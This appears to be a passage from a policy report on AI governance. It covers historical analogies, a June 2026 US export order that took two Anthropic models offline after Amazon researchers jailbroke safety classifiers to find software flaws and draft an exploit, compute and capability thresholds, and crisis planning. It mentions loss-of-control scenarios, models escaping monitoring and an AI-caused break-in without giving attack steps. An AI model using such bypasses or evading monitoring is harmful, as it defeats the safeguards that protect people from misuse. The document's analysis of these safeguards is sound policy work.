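The most promising answer from Hendrycks and colleagues is that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections. AI systems might inspect a data centre's code and report only whether it complied with the rules. That would ease the concern from 1946 that inspectors would learn too much. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the AI inspector. Without something like it, MAIM might deter a huge project in known data centres, but probably not a quiet advance in algorithms.

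### How an analogy chooses a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues considered comparing AI to electricity, ordinary software or the printing press. They preferred nuclear, chemical and biological technologies because the other comparisons "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI". They chose the analogy partly for what it emphasises, and it led them to a security strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, want society to become more resilient instead.

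Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, compares AI with four technologies. Suppose that a company wants to publish the parameters of a model that might help hackers. Each comparison suggests a different response:

| Technology | What happened | What it suggests for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Governments controlled materials and monitored tests. Only ten countries have had nuclear weapons, although Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s | Block publication and track the chips |
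| The internet | The US government paid for early research and then left the standards to engineers and companies | Allow publication and let developers set standards |
| Encryption | The US government restricted exports of strong encryption. Determined users got it anyway, and American companies lost sales | Don't rely on export controls to stop software from spreading |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules | Ask developers to wait until they agree on rules |

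People can reach these four answers without learning anything about the model, because each comparison includes its own assumption about the facts. People who use the nuclear comparison assume that the model is very dangerous and expensive to build, and those who use the internet comparison assume that it poses little danger. Those who cite encryption assume that nobody can stop the copying, and those who cite genetic engineering assume that researchers can agree on the risks.

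The choice of episode matters too. The pause on genetic experiments worked, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to settle a narrow set of safety questions and agree on how to resume. Editing human embryos raised harder ethical questions, and scientists could not agree on a moratorium even after a Chinese researcher announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. A 2023 call to pause large AI experiments also failed, and Vermeer notes that many of its signatories ignored it. Even Asilomar looks less reassuring for security, because Soviet scientists joined the consensus while their government was secretly using genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Vermeer's comparison leaves out this use.

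The history of encryption is a warning about restrictions, though Vermeer thinks the export rules very likely did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption. The rules also encouraged weaker versions for export, which left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

The internet had the opposite problem. Its designers could easily have changed it early on, when few people foresaw the risks, but it became hard to change once the risks were clear. This pattern, known as the Collingridge dilemma, resembles the evidence dilemma in AI policy. By the time the US government wanted changes that would help it intercept communications lawfully, the engineers who set internet standards were able to refuse them.

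Vermeer sets out when each analogy would apply. Nuclear-style control might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If the risks are small, he would look to the internet as a model. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the cooperation between scientists and public bodies seen in genetic engineering, and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

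These conditions are more useful than the analogies because people can check some of them. But the conditions for a given capability can change quickly, since the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months on hacking tasks. A dangerous capability might first appear in a few expensive models, where nuclear-style controls could work, and be free to download before governments had finished negotiating those controls.

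## The US order that withdrew two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, and lifted the order 18 days later. It was trying to contain what it saw as a dangerous capability while only a few expensive models had it. The government published little of its evidence, so much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials and people close to the company.

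### An order that ruled out licensing

Some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump was more reluctant. PBS reported that on 21 May he declined to sign a draft executive order because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

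- A classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The government would also help to choose those partners.

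The order added that nothing in this part of it authorised mandatory licensing of new AI models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June, when agencies still had most of their 60 days left. Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear this release would be the order's first test case. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. Both accounts may be true, which would mean there was no agreed standard for passing the test.

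### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers working for Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards while testing it. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings on Thursday 11 June.

Accounts of how that conversation came about differ. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites sources familiar with Amazon who said Jassy raised the problem on a scheduled White House call about something else. He also told Bessent that he was worried about every frontier model, including other companies' models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Officials may already have been looking for a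 reason to act, since Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

The rest happened on Friday 12 June, in Washington time:

- At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but gave no details.
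- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred access by foreign nationals.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after reading the letter and realising that it would take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

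### The two accounts

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's side on X the next day. He said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said the bypass had given access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

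Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that had been used to find a few minor flaws, all already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

| Point | Officials | Anthropic | Status |
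|---|---|---|---|
| What the letter required | A licence before any foreign person could use either model | The same | Documented (Bloomberg published the letter) |
| What the bypass opened | The restricted abilities of Mythos | Minor flaws that other models can find | Disputed |
| How the company responded | It refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | It had 90 minutes and no details, and never refused a fix | Disputed, mostly through unnamed sources |
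| Whether a China-linked group had used Mythos | Officials suspected it, and it was part of the reason | Officials never raised it in these talks | One unnamed source against a company spokesperson |

Sacks spoke on the record, but he presented his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. Although Anthropic complained about verbal evidence, Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, and by Friday night Anthropic had reviewed the report that it believed was behind the order. Even small facts are in dispute. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they couldn't reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic's spokesperson called "absolutely false".

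The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards in question and was available only to vetted partners. Concern about those partners would explain it better. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos, and that one of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. (A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.) Albergotti (2026) cites the unnamed source on Chinese access in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. If concern about Chinese access was the main reason for the order, no test of the jailbreak could have settled the dispute.

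### What should testers have measured?

Officials and Anthropic were answering different technical questions. Officials asked whether users could get past the safeguards, while Anthropic asked about uplift, meaning whether those users gained anything that other models didn't already offer.

The safeguards had failed by the first measure. Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had set them to block many probably harmless requests as well, as a safety margin. In the company's view, Amazon's technique got some requests in this margin past the classifiers but did not give access to the dangerous abilities that the margin protected.

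By the second measure, the bypass hardly mattered. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was out of line with the findings. Anthropic had given her the report, but others shared her view. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the open letter in which security experts called the models "not uniquely good" also asked the government to lift the restrictions and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically.

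Both measures have a weakness. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one blocks every search for software flaws while the other blocks only finished attacks. A user who gets a model to find a flaw has jailbroken the first company's model but not the second's. A rule that punishes every bypass would therefore encourage companies to block less.

Measuring uplift over the models already on sale can miss gradual change. If five releases in a row each made attackers 20% more productive, attackers would end up about 2.5 times as productive, though no single release would look like a large step. Showing that other models can do the same things is also little reassurance if those models are dangerous too, which was Jassy's worry.

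The most important question was whether the same technique could unlock abilities that only Mythos 5 had. Amazon's examples couldn't rule this out, because a bypass may allow more than testers managed to do with it. A better test would be to give Fable 5, with the bypass, tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and weaker models can't, such as the hardest browser exploits. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it described used Amazon's examples. Officials claimed the opposite but gave no results.

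| Question | Answer in June 2026 | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Did testers get past a safeguard? | Yes | Require a fix, and perhaps suspend the model until it is ready |
| Did they get something that other models don't offer? | Not in Amazon's examples, according to Anthropic | Leave the model on sale while the company fixes the gap |
| Could the technique unlock abilities unique to Mythos 5? | Disputed | Suspend the model if it could |

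The government had a better argument than the Amazon report. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for any model. Someone who fully jailbroke Fable 5 would have the abilities of Mythos 5, which is more than they could get by jailbreaking a weaker model. On this view, officials should compare models with their safeguards off. An administration official seemed to reason this way when telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set.

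Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Axios' account of an official who wanted the model locked down until the government's security systems were hardened, perhaps within weeks. That would be a reason to delay any model as capable as Mythos until defenders were ready, regardless of what Amazon had found. But the fix Anthropic announced targeted one technique and would do little about a universal jailbreak that nobody had found yet.

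### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

The Commerce Department acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. BIS can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation usually needs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

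The letter to Anthropic covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as shipments abroad. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule. So a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco needed a licence, as did a customer in Toronto and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

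Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. The R Street Institute points out that people sign up for cloud services with an email address, without stating their nationality, and can easily disguise their location with software. Since a mistake could bring criminal or civil penalties, Anthropic blocked everyone. Restricting access by nationality also matched the danger poorly. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British hospital. Blocking everyone removed that mismatch, and Axios reports that Lutnick had wanted a complete shutdown anyway.

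Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists several difficulties. BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from any country.

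Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users see only the model's answers, never its parameters or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on those answers. But the same regulations don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

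Rozenshtein found the legal theory more plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. He thought the legal case for banning all foreign access would then depend on the technical question of whether Anthropic's filters worked. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

### How access came back

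Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem, but that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its changes inadequate and asked for more.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A narrower order was therefore workable for a model with few customers, though it would have been much harder for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next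 day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so security would also depend on those answers being too vague to use. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account of the dispute, reports that some users found the model worse than before and more restricted on coding and basic biology questions.

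Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic said could find the same flaws, so the fix achieved very little in terms of uplift. It makes more sense as a wider margin around the abilities that only Mythos has, or as a concession made to get the model back on sale.

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is compatible with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes, since strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability. But these accounts come from the company and an unnamed official.

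The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
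- how easily other people can find it

A common scale would have given both sides something to discuss on 12 June, but it wouldn't necessarily have settled the argument. A bypass that is easy to use but adds little would score high on one criterion and low on another, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh them. The first criterion is also the one on which Anthropic had come off best.

### OpenAI's turn

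On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers, saying the government had requested this. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how the company sent officials the names of customers and officials gave feedback. OpenAI called this a short-term step that should not become the long-term default.

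TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the launch was staggered so that US intelligence agencies could look for threats before hostile users had access. OpenAI's tests had not put GPT-5.6 in the company's highest category of cyber risk. When it attacked Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. To Roytburg and Nolan, the strongest version appeared slightly weaker than Mythos 5. Two weeks earlier, officials had said that models below the Mythos threshold were not a threat, so either they judged GPT-5.6 to be closer to that threshold than OpenAI did, or they had changed it.

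The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The restriction lasted 12 days and applied before release, so it disrupted customers much less than the order against Anthropic had.

### Licensing in practice

Critics say the government now licenses frontier models, despite the clause in the June order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and now criticises it, also calls the system informal licensing.

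No law requires a developer to ask for permission. Anthropic needed a licence from 12 to 30 June, but that requirement has ended, and OpenAI described its own cooperation as voluntary.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, came close to saying what would happen to a developer that declined to cooperate. According to S&P Global (2026), he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A large American developer would be unwise to treat a request to cooperate as optional. The critics are therefore mostly right about how the system works, although the legal basis for enforcing it remains doubtful.

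Many critics of the order don't object to the government having the power to block models. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law, and Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. They object that the order has no published criteria and no appeal, and that the government could favour one company over another without outsiders knowing. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

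### The case for speed

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the government's best defence. If a jailbreak might give foreign users dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later, because a suspension is easy to reverse, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

If an official thinks a day of access to a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as a day of needless shutdown, suspension is justified whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. On the evening of 12 June, given a worrying report from a respected company, 2% was not an unreasonable estimate.

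This argument is stronger for the first few days than for the rest of the withdrawal. Costs and risks both grow daily, so the threshold stays at about 2%, but the probability should change with new evidence. Testers could have tried Amazon's examples on weaker models within days. If the results matched Anthropic's, officials needed another reason to keep Fable 5 offline for the rest of June, such as a further test of the bypass or the state of the government's own defences.

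The US government could also have acted quickly without keeping the evidence from Anthropic, which had to make the repair. The suspension did harm that lasted beyond 1 July. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting, and politicians elsewhere in Europe used the episode to argue for relying less on American technology.

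### What outsiders cannot check

The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article on licensing, so the two articles are not independent. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

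The government has good reasons to keep some of the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and the tasks might reveal which weaknesses in American systems worry the NSA most. But the government could publish the rules of the test without the questions, including how capable a model must be to count as covered, how large a computing budget it gets, and whether its safeguards are on. AISI's experiments with token budgets showed that changing the budget alone can turn a failure into a success.

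Secrecy about the June decision is harder to defend now that the episode is over. Kessler told the House that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that does such evaluations. The letter came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. An official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings in that time, while another told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. Neither official said what the tests were or whether the government finished them before sending the letter.

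Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether officials found something worse than Amazon did, or whether they ever compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5. Companies preparing their next models can't learn from the case what they would have to fix, and Congress can't check whether the government holds Anthropic and its competitors to the same standard.

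## Thresholds and plans that do not depend on one forecast

In June 2026, Anthropic had no published standard to consult on what would cause a model to be withdrawn. Lawmakers can write such a standard in advance, even if they disagree about how fast AI will improve. They can base duties on how much computing power went into a model or on a described level of ability. Governments can also prepare for crises without agreeing on which is most likely.

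### Counting operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that a law uses as a stand-in for capability. Whether a model meets it depends only on the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used in training. For a standard language model, this is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

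Lawmakers chose training compute as the measure because bigger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can calculate compute before training starts. Nobody has to choose test tasks or decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small companies.

| Law | Threshold | What happens above it |
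|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report on the model, and companies with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must have a safety plan and report incidents |

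The EU law covers the model in the example, but the two state laws don't. The European Commission can also add models below the EU threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that a colleague clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. SB 53 also counts later training, so most of that year's Claude models fall below the 10²⁶ threshold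 even by the law's own method.

The effect on a rule set at 10²⁶ depends on whether its duties apply to individual models or to companies. A duty to publish a report when releasing a model above the threshold doesn't cover most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. Anthropic publishes long reports anyway, but a less open company wouldn't have to. A duty to have a safety plan still applies if the company has trained even one model above the threshold. Anthropic may well have done so, since Kaplan said only "most" and, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN, his statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶.

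Nesov also guesses that improvements available in 2026 let developers get the same result with about a third of the computing power. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations now takes 10²⁶. To keep covering models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to divide a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by three, and a second improvement of that size would require lowering it to about 10²⁵.

Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, though SB 53 might have missed it anyway because nobody was hurt. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks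 it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible, but lowering the threshold extends a law's reach without making its requirements stricter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

David Sacks objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures, published four days later, show that this comparison doesn't hold for most of the year's Claude models. The worry about costs is fair, and SB 53 partly addresses it by exempting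 low-revenue companies from some of its duties. But such exemptions leave a gap in coverage that grows as training gets cheaper.

### Would another number work better?

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

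Loss reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency, which a count of operations does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considered loss much better than compute alone for this reason. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149.

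A limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned might create its own safety problems. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic wants to combine several measures: what a finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new systems AI already does.

### If a model can do this, then we will do that

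A capability threshold is a level of measured or suspected ability at which a rule or a company's commitment takes effect. Developers who use one make an if-then commitment to add protections or hold a model back if it reaches that level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons of mass destruction. Nobody has to predict when a model will be able to do this, but someone has to test models to notice when one can.

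When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having established that the model crossed its weapons threshold. It did so because it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In a small trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The protections included filters that block dangerous questions about weapons and stronger security against theft of the model.

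The effect of a capability threshold depends heavily on whether a rule applies only once tests show that a model has crossed it, or applies unless tests rule that out. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a certain kind of weapons task, and a model solves 8 out of 20. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to over 60%, so only the second rule would apply. If the model solved 80 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%, and neither rule would apply. The second rule therefore gives a company a reason to test more, while the first rewards it for testing less.

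A "cannot rule out" rule has a different weakness, because better models make almost everything hard to rule out. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a February 2026 review of a later model, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but said the process behind that decision was breaking down. In November, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities AI research depends on were also getting harder to measure.

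### Who says the threshold has been met?

Under a voluntary policy, the company usually decides whether a threshold has been crossed. Its staff choose the tasks and the computing budget, and its executives judge whether a rise from 25% to 63% counts as significant help. A public health official might draw the line elsewhere, because she would lose nothing from a delayed launch. The policy fixes what happens after the threshold is crossed, but people can still disagree about whether it has been crossed, for the same reasons they disagreed about the danger before the threshold existed.

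Outsiders also struggle to compare companies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Outside auditors would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would still have to decide how much help from a model is too much.

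Companies' commitments have become weaker. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes policies that firmly promised to withhold any model that lacked the required safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which Mengesha and colleagues say makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by rivals. They argue that a firm with duties to shareholders can't bear the cost of restraint alone. Thresholds still have some effect, as when OpenAI briefly delayed Astra in August.

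A company's promise to slow down only if its rivals do makes sense when a careless rival would otherwise take the lead. But if every company waits for the others to slow down first, none will. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pay into a common fund to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When the players didn't know what threshold would trigger the catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI companies that disagree about which abilities are dangerous are in a similar position.

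Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and agencies file their if-then plans in advance. An organization that failed to act when its own trigger was met could lose a bond. This would make it harder to make a promise and then forget it, but someone would have to rule that the trigger had been met before the organization lost its bond.

### Three proposals in Congress

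Three US proposals would move more of this judgement from companies to the government. None was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
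| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What triggers action | A judgement that a model is dangerous | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to use an advanced model, even only inside the company |
| Main powers | Block a model, but set no binding safety standards | Refuse permission to release | Set safety standards, block a model, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

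MONITOR puts the burden of proof on developers by keeping a model off the market until it is approved. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which developed around an executive order that disclaimed licensing. Under FRONTIER, a developer needs no licence, so the government has to act to stop a release. An unclear test result is therefore more likely to leave the model available. The original July version of the bill imposed duties that varied with the developer's size and sought uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals.

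The SAFE AI draft would require evaluators to test a model before the company used it internally, which rules about release do not cover. It would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to model development, and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such limits, CAISI would need a way to measure growth. Training compute would not capture the efficiency gains that Kaplan described, and METR finds it increasingly difficult to measure capabilities with tests.

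One part of the draft needs no threshold. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company would have to pay for damage from an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face whether or not a test had predicted it. Liability is less useful against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

The draft's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, for what Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls "a serious and immediate danger". Most other measures would start only after 18 months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated early in the year that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18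 months. Until the other measures start, the government would rely mainly on the emergency powers, and an official would have to decide at short notice what counts as serious and immediate.

### Choosing without the odds

Even a good trigger does little if nobody is ready to respond to it. Governments usually prepare by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the country's plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national security assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year. These cutoffs exclude many AI risks for which nobody can give a reliable probability.

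Robust decision-making starts with the available plans instead of the most likely future. Analysts test each plan against hundreds of plausible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then improve it. One common way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best one for that future. The losses in this example are invented, with the regret in brackets:

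| Plan | AI progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 30 (15) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Train a response team | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |
| License all advanced models | 40 (40) | 20 (5) | 30 (0) | 40 |

The response team is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but its loss is never far above the lowest. Licensing would instead be the choice under the minimax criterion, because its worst loss is 40, compared with 50 for the response team and 100 for doing nothing. Licensing would also have the smallest regret if its loss when progress stalled were less than 20 instead of 40. Officials who disagree about the speed of AI progress could therefore investigate now how large that loss would be.

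The method requires a list of plans, a list of possible futures and an estimate of how each plan would do in each future. It does not indicate when to revisit a plan, so planners name warning signs that should make them reconsider. It fails if the list of futures omits the one that occurs, or if the estimated losses are badly wrong.

### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot of a related method, capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners already use. Here "capability" means something a government can do. Mengesha's team built a library of 28 crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each group they varied three features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and they chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood.

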